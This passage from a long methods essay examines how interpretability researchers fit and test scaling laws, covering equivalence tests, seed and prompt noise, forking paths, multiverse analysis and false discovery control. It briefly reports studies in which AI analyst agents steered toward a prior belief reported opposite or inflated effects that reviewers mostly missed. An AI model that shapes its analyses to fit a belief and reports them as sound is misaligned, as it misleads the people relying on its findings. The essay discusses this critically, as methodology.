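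More data did not end the biologists' dispute. With 600 species over five orders of magnitude and σ = 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.004, and the two exponents would be more than 20 standard errors apart. But some analyses of several hundred mammals have supported one exponent and some the other, depending on whether researchers adjusted for body temperature, which species they left out and how they allowed for shared ancestry. Some analyses also found that the relation curves on log-log axes, so the exponent depends on the range of masses in the sample. The standard error reflects none of this because it is calculated on the assumption that the line is straight and the points are comparable. Fitting exponents for neural networks involves similar choices, such as which checkpoints and model families to include.

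### When similar exponents suggest a common law

Dravid and colleagues stress that the exponents from different families all lie between about 0.5 and 0.7. How impressive this is depends partly on how much the exponents could have varied. The number of matches can't exceed the number of neurons, so the exponent can't stay above 1 indefinitely, and it is positive whenever larger models share more neurons. If exponents were drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, the chance that they would all fall within 0.2 of one another would be about 0.7% for five exponents, 10% for three and 36% for two. Because the five language curves share so many models, they probably count as only two or three independent exponents.

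The vision results are better evidence because they come from different models and different training data than the Pythia and OPT results. Dravid and colleagues matched image generators with three families of image classifiers and encoders, and the exponents again fell between about 0.5 and 0.7. This agreement makes it unlikely that the growth is peculiar to one text collection or one developer's recipe. It is weaker evidence for a shared exponent, because with 100 times as many neurons, the number of matches would grow by a factor of 10 if the exponent were 0.5 and by a factor of 25 if it were 0.7.

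A direct test compares the spread of the exponents with their standard errors. Suppose five independent families had exponents of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. If each had a standard error of 0.04, like the Pythia refit, differences this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time under a common exponent, so the families would have different exponents. With standard errors of 0.10, the same exponents would be compatible with a common value, but also with quite different ones. Similar exponents therefore support a common law only when their standard errors are small enough for the test to detect a real difference.

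The test also needs to include model families that could have broken the pattern. Dravid and colleagues report that matches do not rise steadily with size in DINOv3, a vision model family, although its predecessor, DINOv2, follows the trend. They suggest that the cause is an extra training constraint that keeps DINOv3's intermediate representations similar to those from earlier in training. They have not tested this explanation, so we can't yet predict which new families the power law should cover.

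## Showing that a quantity stays constant

Large standard errors can make different exponents look alike and a changing quantity look constant. Researchers often claim that a quantity is constant because a line fitted against model size has a slope that does not differ significantly from zero. But a small or noisy study will usually find no significant slope whether or not the quantity changes. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) count treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect among the most widespread misreadings of statistics in science.

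Suppose someone measures an observable in five models, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ parameters, with one training run each. If x is the base-10 logarithm of model size, the squared deviations of x from its mean add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5. If the measurements scatter around the fitted line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is σ/√2.5, or 0.632σ per tenfold increase in size.

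For a fraction such as relative depth, σ might be 0.06, which gives a standard error of 0.038. The 95% interval then extends about 0.12 on each side. A true drift of 0.05 per tenfold increase would change the observable by 0.10 across the five models, but the usual test would detect it only about 16% of the time.

### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the drift is too large to ignore. The researcher fixes a margin Δ in advance and tries to reject the hypothesis that

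β ≤ −Δ or β ≥ Δ,

where β is the true slope. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, gives the calculation. If b is the estimated slope and SE its standard error, then both (b + Δ)/SE and (Δ − b)/SE must exceed the 95th percentile of the t distribution, which has n − 2 degrees of freedom for a line through n points. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the slope lies inside the margin. A 90% interval gives an error rate of 5%, because the true slope can lie beyond only one end of the margin.

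The test separates cases that "no significant trend" groups together. If the interval crosses an edge of the margin, the result is inconclusive, even if the interval includes zero. If the interval lies inside the margin but excludes zero, the drift is real but negligible.

The slope can also be zero when the quantity changes nonlinearly, as with the values 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. A careful researcher would therefore also test whether the average at each size lies within a margin of the overall average. If every size must pass, the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra condition makes a false pass less likely.

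### How many seeds the test needs

In the five-model example, the 90% interval extends 2.35 standard errors, or 0.089, on each side of the estimated slope. With a margin of 0.05, the models would fail the test even if the estimated slope were zero. If all the scatter comes from seeds, averaging r seeds at each size divides the standard error by √r. The interval can then fit within the margin if r is at least (0.089/0.05)², or about 3.2, so the study needs at least four seeds per size, or 20 training runs.

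A true drift uses up part of the margin, so the requirement becomes (0.089/(0.05 − |β|))².

| True drift per tenfold increase | Seeds per size if the estimate equals the true drift | Seeds per size for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.03 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.04 | 80 | About 160 |

The numbers in the middle column give only a 40 to 60% chance of passing, because the estimate varies from study to study.

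These figures come from fitting a line to the five size averages. Treating every run as a separate point gives more degrees of freedom, so two seeds per size would be just enough when the estimated slope is zero. But this assumes the true averages lie exactly on a line. If one size deviates from the line because of its shape or learning rate, all its seeds share the deviation, so adding seeds doesn't remove it.

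Spreading the same five models from 10⁷ to 10¹¹ parameters would halve the standard error, as would training four seeds at each size. Both options are expensive. Biderman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 25 seeds of the Pythia suite would cost about $10 million in computing, so they trained each size once.

PolyPythias has ten seeds at each of five sizes, which would give a 90% interval of ±0.039 if σ were 0.06. It could then establish constancy within a margin of 0.05 if the estimated drift were below about 0.01, but only between 14 and 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in seed, but its developers have not released it.

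### Choosing a margin

The most useful margin is the smallest drift that would change a decision. For example, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports that patients with back pain start to feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, so a smaller difference can count as none. According to Tomek and colleagues, drug regulators have agreed to treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Interpretability researchers have no agreed standard of this kind.

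A decision about a larger model depends on the total drift, so the margin must account for how far the researcher wants to extrapolate. The table shows what a steady drift adds up to in a model a thousand times larger than the largest one measured.

| Drift per tenfold increase | Change in a relative depth | Shift in an 80-layer model | Change in a quantity with this exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.4 layers | ×1.07 |
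| 0.02 | 0.06 | 4.8 layers | ×1.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 12 layers | ×1.41 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 24 layers | ×2.00 |

Suppose a probe works about equally well anywhere within four layers of the best one in an 80-layer model. The best layer can then drift by at most 0.05 of the model's depth in total, or about 0.017 for each tenfold increase in model size over a thousandfold range. Under the assumptions of the five-model example, showing that the drift is within this margin would take 29 seeds per size, even if the estimated slope were zero. For an exponent, the regulators' upper limit of 1.25 over a thousandfold increase in size corresponds to a margin of 0.032.

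Researchers can also base the margin on the spread between seeds. If a tenfold increase in size changes the observable by less than a new seed does, researchers are unlikely to detect the drift by comparing one model at each of two sizes. The test also takes less compute, because a margin of one seed standard deviation needs only three seeds per size if the estimated slope is zero, whatever the standard deviation is.

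However, a seed-based margin is widest for the noisiest observables. Drift also accumulates with model size, while seed noise does not, so a drift of one seed standard deviation per tenfold increase in size adds up to three standard deviations over a thousandfold increase. A decision-based margin is therefore better for extrapolation, and the seed spread is more useful for planning how many runs to train.

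A margin based on seeds also makes the test invalid if it is calculated from the same data and treated as fixed. In *Equivalence Tests*, a widely used primer, Lakens (2017) suggests defining the margin as a multiple of the sample standard deviation. Campbell objects because a hypothesis has to concern the unknown true values. In Campbell's simulations, this approach raised the error rate above its stated level in large samples. A researcher can avoid this by estimating the seed spread from separate training runs, or by testing the ratio of the slope to the true spread with a method that allows for uncertainty in both.

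### The probability that the drift is small

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the drift lies within the margin, which Bayesians call the region of practical equivalence. It combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing what the researcher believed about the slope beforehand. With the usual flat priors, the updated distribution for the slope is a t distribution centred on the estimate, with the same standard error and degrees of freedom as before. If the estimated slope is zero in the five-model example, the probability that the true drift is within 0.05 is 72% with one seed per size and 92% with four.

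This is more informative than a pass or fail, but it depends on the prior when there are few models. Suppose the prior on the slope is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The slope then has a 98.8% probability of being within the margin before any data are collected. Five single-seed models with an estimated slope of zero raise that probability only to 99.5%, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior.

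*How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) describes John Kruschke's decision rule, which accepts equivalence only if the whole 95% posterior interval lies within the margin. With flat priors, this rule is stricter than the equivalence test and would need six seeds per model size instead of four.

Changing the statistical method does not make up for too few models. One study recommended a Bayesian method because the standard equivalence test had little power in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, later compared frequentist and Bayesian methods on simulated data from two groups, adjusting the methods so that each wrongly declared equivalence equally often. The two Bayesian methods had almost exactly the same power as the best frequentist test, regardless of the prior.

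### Is effective depth a constant fraction?

The claim that models of all sizes use about the same fraction of their depth has not been checked with an equivalence test, but the published numbers are detailed enough to run one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) introduced the idea of effective depth, mostly using ten mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues then measured it in four sizes of Qwen2.5, in three versions each: a base model, an instruction-tuned one and one trained to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

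Hu and colleagues recorded the switch from erasing to reinforcing and two other measures. One is the layer at which the decoded prediction's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The other is the layer at which the decoded prediction's five most likely tokens first overlap sufficiently with the final five. They report one value for each model, task and measure, with no intervals or margin, and each model size comes from a single training run.

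The table shows the slopes for the instruction-tuned models, fitted to the published layer numbers, with 90% intervals. AIME24 is a set of problems from a high-school mathematics contest.

| Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from erasing to reinforcing | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.18) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
| Distance from final prediction | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.27) | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.12) |
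| Overlap of likeliest tokens | 0.08 (−0.003 to 0.17) | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) |

All nine intervals include zero, so none of the trends is significant. But none of the intervals lies within ±0.05. The smallest margin that would contain any of them is about ±0.11, which would allow a shift of a third of the network's depth over a thousandfold increase in size. With flat priors, the probability that the drift is within ±0.05 is between 46 and 67% for the first measure and between 15 and 55% for the other two. The data therefore establish neither constancy nor drift. The intervals also don't include the extra uncertainty for a new model family.

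The first measure can vary between versions of a model of the same size. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model has a ratio of 0.43 in the base version, 0.75 after instruction tuning and 0.61 after reasoning training. The base models are not comparable across sizes, because only the two smaller of the four are specialised for mathematics. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the second measure is 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

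*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a clearer drift on one task. It measured the depth at which predictions settle, as a fraction of the model's layers, in three sizes of Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, this depth rose from 0.75 in the 3-billion-parameter model to 0.82 at 7 billion and 0.90 at 14 billion, a slope of 0.22 per tenfold increase in parameters (90% interval 0.12 to 0.31). This was the steepest of the study's four series, and on questions about tables the depth rose only from 0.89 to 0.92. Predictions on GSM8K settled two layers earlier than Hu and colleagues found for the 7-billion-parameter model and two layers later for the 14-billion one, so details of the analysis can shift the fraction by 0.04 to 0.07.

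Other experiments give some reason to expect a constant fraction. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that each middle layer rotates the residual stream less in deeper Pythia models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Both results suggest that deeper models spread similar work over more layers. But neither study estimated how far the switching point drifts with size, so both are compatible with a small but important drift.

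### Noise from prompts, analysis settings and seeds

To plan an equivalence test, a researcher needs to know σ and where it comes from. If each of r seeds at one size gets its own sample of p prompts, the variance of the average for that size is

σ²_size + σ²_seed/r + σ²_prompt/(r·p),

where σ_size describes how far that size's true average lies from the line. More prompts shrink only the last term. Suppose σ_seed is 0.05 and σ_prompt is 0.2. Ignoring σ_size, one model measured on ten prompts has a standard error of 0.081. Using 400 prompts reduces this to 0.051, but no number of prompts can bring it below 0.05.

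The best data on noise from prompts and settings concern circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studied methods that score each connection in a network by how much it affects the output, average the scores over prompts and keep the top connections. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

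Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. Across models and tasks, the average Jaccard index between two of these circuits was 0.56. At that index, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. On the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, the index was 0.67 in GPT-2 Small and 0.39 in Llama 3.2 1B. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable above 0.8, a level that only one of the eight combinations of model and task reached. Rewording the prompts had less effect, with an average index of 0.80.

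The lower stability in Llama matters for comparisons across sizes. If circuits from larger models vary more between samples of prompts, they will overlap less with a small model's circuit even if the mechanism is the same. However, the two models also differ in family and training, so comparing them can't show that size causes the instability.

Analysis settings made an even larger difference. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuit for naming the recipient had between 3 and 12 connections, and the one for choosing a later year had between 10 and 33. A power law with exponent 0.3 would produce the same fourfold difference in the size of the recipient circuit over a hundredfold increase in model size. All seven circuits for naming the recipient gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the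 range may partly reflect methods that failed to find a working circuit.

Using the same settings for every model removes errors that are equal at all sizes, but not errors that change with size. For example, a fixed cut-off may keep too many connections in larger models, and averaging over prompts or seeds will not correct this. Repeating the whole equivalence test under several reasonable settings would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

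Random choices within the analysis also add noise. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) includes a control that disables randomly chosen heads. For Pythia 1B, it first reported 36% from a single random draw, but eight further draws averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, nine draws differed by only about one percentage point. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder with a new seed, often fewer than half of its features reappear. Researchers can average out this noise without training another language model.

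Measuring noise from the language model's own training seed takes the most compute. Méloux and colleagues used released models, so their results don't include it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) measured it for heads that help a model identify the meaning of an ambiguous word by attending to a clue, such as "marinated" before "lamb". In nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 about half the time and in layer 4 otherwise, much like Trott's previous-token heads.

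This model has six layers, so the head's relative depth varies across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If the spread were that large at every size, the five-model study would need seven seeds per size instead of four to establish constancy within 0.05. The spread may be smaller in deeper models, since moving by one layer changes relative depth by 0.17 in a 6-layer model but by only 0.03 in a 36-layer one. A study should therefore estimate the spread separately at each size, and may need more seeds for its smallest models than for its largest.

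## Choosing the observable after seeing the data

Confidence intervals and equivalence tests have their stated error rates only if the results did not influence which observable the researcher chose or how they measured it. Interpretability researchers can choose among many observables, and measuring each one involves further choices that readers rarely notice.

### The choices behind one plot

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues reported a power law for models' ability to recognise a test. The table lists seven choices behind their main plot.

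| Choice | What they used | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The best-scoring layer of each model | The same relative depth in every model |
| Token positions | An average over the prompt | The last token |
| Metric | Distance of the AUROC from 0.5 | The AUROC itself |
| Prompt format | Each developer's default template | One plain format for all models |
| Prompt set | 400 prompts from one dataset | Prompts from several datasets |
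| Size axis | Parameters | Width or depth |
| Models | Instruction-tuned models, without Qwen2.5 | The same, with Qwen2.5 |

Two options for each of the seven rows already give 2⁷ = 128 possible analyses. Most of the options they used can be defended, even ignoring whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5. Manek, who used nearly the same probes, took each probe's direction from a single token but averaged its scores over the whole prompt, so the sign of a score has no fixed meaning.

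Some analysis choices affect only some of a paper's claims. Chaudhary and colleagues set a classification threshold on the same 400 prompts they used for testing. This would inflate an accuracy figure but not the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Normalising the layer number by the model's depth changes the claim about where the best layer lies but not the trend in the AUROC.

The choice of models depended on the results, since Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen2.5 partly because of its unusual scores, which did not rise with size. But they kept Gemma 3 27B, which also departed from the general pattern. Its best layer was layer 3, and Qwen2.5 32B's was layer 2. A rule that removed every model with a very early peak would have excluded both.

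Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this matters even if a researcher runs only one analysis. They distinguish a test fixed in advance from "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. They consider an intermediate case much more common, in which the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. If y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices, the result is then T(y; φ(y)) rather than T(y; φ).

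A p-value describes what would happen if the study were repeated with other data, so it has to account for the analyses the researcher would have run on those data. Suppose Gemma's scores had failed to rise instead of Qwen's. The researcher could have found equally sensible reasons to exclude Gemma. They would have run only one analysis in either case, and reported a rising trend in both.

### A good fit among many candidates

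The effect of selection is easiest to calculate when an observable has no relation to size. With five sizes and an R² of 0.95, the slope of the fitted line is 7.55 standard errors from zero. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the slope is at least this far from zero about 0.5% of the time. If a researcher tries m independent candidates, the chance that at least one reaches an R² of 0.95 is

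1 − (1 − 0.0048)^m.

The chance is 9% for 20 candidates and 62% for 200. To keep it below 5% with 200 candidates, the researcher would have to require an R² of about 0.993. Variants of one analysis, such as the 128 above, reuse the same activations, so they count as fewer than 128 independent candidates.

However, many internal quantities change with model size, because width, depth and performance do too. The next table gives the chance that such an observable reaches an R² of 0.95 if it drifts linearly across five evenly spaced sizes.

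| Total drift, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of R² of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 99% |

If 100 of 200 candidates drift by ten standard deviations, about 64 will pass. A curved relation can pass too. The values 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 follow a curve, but a straight line fitted to them has an R² of 0.96. Requiring an R² of 0.993 would reject this curve and reduce the number that pass from about 64 to about 7. But that threshold keeps the chance of any pass below 5% only if none of the 200 candidates is related to size.

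Shared drift also makes observables look related. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 80 pairs of structural and functional circuit measurements across five Pythia models. In 47 pairs, a correlation that looked strong with all models pooled reversed or disappeared within individual models. In another comparison, the correlation between circuit size and the share of connections common to all input conditions was 0.96 with models pooled but averaged 0.01 within a model.

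### The flattest of many curves

A researcher looking for a constant will pick the flattest curve instead of the straightest. In the previous section's example of five single-seed models, the slope had a standard error of 0.038 per tenfold increase in size. If 25 independent observables all truly drift by 0.05, each has a 9% chance of an estimated slope within 0.01 of zero, so there is a 90% chance that at least one looks almost perfectly flat. If the researcher trained new seeds and measured that observable again, its expected slope would still be 0.05.

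An equivalence test doesn't remove the problem, because its 5% error rate applies to a single observable chosen in advance. If 20 independent candidates each drift by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

Searching for flat curves also favours observables that respond to hardly anything. A probe scores 0.5 in every model if it detects nothing, and 1 if the distinction is very easy. Researchers should therefore show that a measurement changes when it ought to, for example between a trained and an untrained network, before calling it conserved.

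### 15,840 analyses of one model

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much analysis choices can change a conclusion about circuits. The question came from the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. If a company submits a circuit as an explanation of its system, a second analyst with the same tool should reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. The analyses combined different settings for seven choices:

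- the objective for scoring connections
- the signal that replaces a removed connection
- the altered prompts that supply this signal
- the metric for how well the circuit works
- the threshold it has to reach
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that selects the prompts

Every setting came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a claim.

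Fixed computer code turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N circuits give claim c, the chance that two analyses disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c·(n_c − 1) / [N·(N − 1)].

The disagreement F was 73.2%. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, was a sparse circuit in late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced F to 59.4%, while standardising any other single choice reduced F by at most about three percentage points.

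Circuit size caused much of the disagreement. Mahale removed size from the claim, leaving only the layer band, and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The claims still differed in 27.1% of pairs. This average includes 2,692 very large circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, that all led to the same claim, probably because circuits of that size involve nearly every component, as random ones do. Among smaller circuits, between 34 and 58% of pairs of equal size led to different claims when the claim included the size class.

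The discovered circuits do contain some information about the model. When size was held fixed, random circuits disagreed in 42% of pairs, compared with 27% for discovered ones. But discarding analyses made the sample uneven, because one metric lost 0.3% of its analyses and another lost 78%. The 73.2% figure therefore describes the combinations that remained, not an even sample of published practice.

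The study covers one model and one task, so it gives no evidence about whether disagreement grows with model size. Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. In a comparison across sizes, a researcher who adjusts the settings separately for each model could make circuits appear at the same relative depth in all of them.

### Many circuits for one mechanism

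Different circuits may describe the same mechanism. The best case for this is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using words from different frequency bands. Circuits for different bands shared 37 to 76% of their distinct connections on average, depending on the model. But connections found for only one band improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own.

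They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Disabling components in six of these models confirmed that copying and recall used different parts of the network. The two circuits overlapped by only 21%, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

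Mahale replies that circuits for the same mechanism should succeed and fail on the same examples. In Mahale's study, two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa was 0.015, so the circuits' accuracies alone would produce almost all of the agreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues had found agreement of 78 to 93% in the four larger Pythia models.

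Neither agreement figure settles the question. Accuracy in Mahale's study ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. If a circuit counts as correct when it prefers the right one of two names, 51% is close to guessing, and there is no reason to expect circuits that don't perform the task to agree. At 95% accuracy, kappa depends on a few errors. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, note a related problem: kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Accuracy alone could also produce high agreement. The larger Pythia circuits averaged 88 to 96% accuracy, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

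The transfer experiments are better evidence than either figure. They show that one mechanism can produce many circuits when the inputs vary, but they don't cover most of the settings Mahale varied. A similar test on those of Mahale's circuits that perform the task well would address the disagreement directly.

The objection also doesn't justify claims about where circuits are or how large they are. If one mechanism can produce both an early, distributed circuit and a late, sparse one, then location and size partly depend on the search procedure. If either stays constant across model sizes, that may be because of the procedure rather than the models.

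### Reporting every analysis

Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considers adjusted significance thresholds, preregistration, sensitivity analyses and a different approach to hypothesis testing. Researchers can apply adjusted thresholds and sensitivity analyses to data they have already collected, but they need a record of what they tried. An R² of 0.95 is impressive if the observable was the only one tested, but it is about what chance would produce if the observable was the best of 200.

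Reviewers can't recover that number from the final report. Miao and colleagues gave AI agents the same data and question but opposite prior beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. On a question about immigration and support for the welfare state, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any relation. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports across four questions, and most human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

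Giving the analysis to an AI agent doesn't remove the analyst's influence. When Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, changed the agents' instructions from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. They recommend publishing the prompts along with the code and data. AI agents do have an advantage over human analysts, because researchers can log every model the agents fit.

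Li and colleagues provide a checklist of the choices to report about a fit in a scaling study. A study of an internal observable should also report the layers, prompts and scores the researcher tried and any models they excluded.

### Running all the defensible analyses

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. For the evaluation-awareness plot, they could report the slope from each of the 128 analyses. If 120 slopes were positive and similar, the choices would hardly affect the result. If 70 were positive and 58 negative, the published plot would depend more on one particular set of choices than on the models.

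The share of analyses that agree is not the probability that a claim is true, because the analyses use the same data and someone has to decide which ones are reasonable. Adding five variants of one option, for example, gives that option more weight. Mahale therefore does not calculate a p-value across the combinations and recommends reporting how many analyses failed under each setting.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents sample and record analyses. When they applied it to human teams' analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% of the reported results fell in the most extreme 5% of the range.

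For circuits, *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same scored network under several settings and keeps only the connections that remain under every setting. If each stricter setting kept a subset of what the previous one kept, the consensus would be the strictest circuit, so *CIRCUS* makes the threshold for components stricter while loosening the one for connections, and vice versa. Méloux and colleagues similarly recommend resampling the prompts and reporting how stable a circuit is.

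### Controlling the false discovery rate

Sometimes a researcher wants to keep many findings from a search, not only the best. The maximum-statistic correction used for layer pairs can then be too strict, because it limits the chance of even one false positive. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest k for which

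p₍k₎ ≤ k·q / m,

and accepts the first k findings, where q is the chosen false discovery rate. For example, with 200 tests and q = 0.1, a researcher can accept 40 findings if the 40th p-value is at most 0.02. A Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, would require each p-value to be at most 0.00025. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence.

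Bayat Makou and colleagues used this method in a second experiment, on subject–verb agreement. They tested whether circuits in five models worked better on the word frequencies used to find them. The smallest p-value was 1/216, the lowest their permutation test could give. The correction multiplied it by five, to 0.023, and it was the only one of the five p-values to remain below 0.05.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can't fix a poorly chosen null hypothesis. If the null is "no relation to size", every observable that drifts steadily with size is a true discovery, whether or not it follows a power law. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly says that the correction addresses chance results, but not a measurement of one thing presented as evidence of another, such as a probe's accuracy taken as proof that the network computes a concept.

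### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

Multiple testing is an especially serious problem for sparse autoencoders because they have tens of thousands of features, many of them correlated. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this by using knockoffs, artificial copies of the features, as negative controls. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but it is generated without using the labels the researcher wants to predict.

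Enkhbayar looked for features related to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features trained on one layer of Pythia-70M. The analysis kept the 512 most active features and created a knockoff for each. A penalised regression then predicted sentiment from all 1,024 variables. The score for feature j is

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the coefficient of the real feature and β̃_j that of its knockoff. If a feature adds no information about sentiment beyond what the others provide, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

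(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q.

With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features therefore had scores of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

The guarantee requires the knockoffs to reproduce the full joint distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with a matching covariance. Autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so a normal distribution fits them poorly, which weakens the guarantee. The 10% limit also applies to the average share of false positives over repetitions, so the share among these 129 could be higher.

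Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the 512 features represent noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that. A feature may also fail because the sample is too small or because another feature carries the same information. The initial filter didn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test, but it may have removed rare features that matter.

Keeping only the 512 most active features in each model limits the count of selected features to 512, even if larger models have many more relevant features. A constant count across model sizes could then result from the filter.

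### What exploratory search can do

Exploratory search is good for finding candidate observables, since theory rarely determines which layer, score or prompt set to use. It can also show which choices change a result and provide the noise estimates needed to plan a larger study. It can even refute broad claims without training new models. If an observable is claimed to be constant in all models but clearly drifts across existing models under most reasonable analyses, the claim is wrong.

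Even a perfect correction for the number of tests can't establish that a pattern found by searching will continue in other models. The correction deals with chance in the data already collected, but the pattern may still come from peculiarities that the tested models share. It also can't account for choices that nobody recorded or failed searches that other researchers never published.

In a related field, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from a model's training loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they report a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases, and find that apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Someone who saw only the successful cases would think these laws far more reliable than they are.

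Suppose 4 of 200 candidates are truly conserved, and a test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. On average, about 13 candidates will pass, but only about 3 of them will be conserved. If those 13 are then tested on new models, with the same pass rates and every choice fixed in advance, about 3 will pass again, and around 84% of those will be conserved.

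## Explaining why the pattern should hold: derived exponents, limits and collapsing curves

A pattern that holds again in new models of the same sizes is probably not a product of selection, but it may still stop holding at larger sizes. More measurements in the same size range can't show whether it will. Of the five curves fitted to the Pythia counts of shared neurons, four fitted about equally well, but their predictions for larger models differed sixfold.

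A derivation shows which curve follows from a set of assumptions about how networks work. Researchers can then test those assumptions separately from the curve and ask at what model size they would fail. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory if a wrong theory would have been less likely to make it. If a correct theory always passes a test and a wrong one passes with probability q, passing multiplies the odds in favour of the theory by 1/q.

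| What the theory fixes in advance | Example | Chance that a wrong theory passes | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | The count rises with size | 1/2 | 2 |
| Form | The count follows a particular kind of curve | 4/5, since four of the five curves fitted | 1.25 |
| Number | The exponent is within 0.05 of a stated value | 1/10, if it could lie anywhere from 0 to 1 | 10 |

Predicting the form of the curve adds little here because many curves fit five points. Predicting the exponent also adds a limited amount because the data are imprecise. The interval for the Pythia exponent, from 0.56 to 0.81, covers a quarter of the range from 0 to 1, so a correct prediction would multiply the odds by only about 4.

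### A model of features competing for neurons

Dravid and colleagues propose a derivation of their power law for shared neurons. It treats a network as dividing a limited budget among features:

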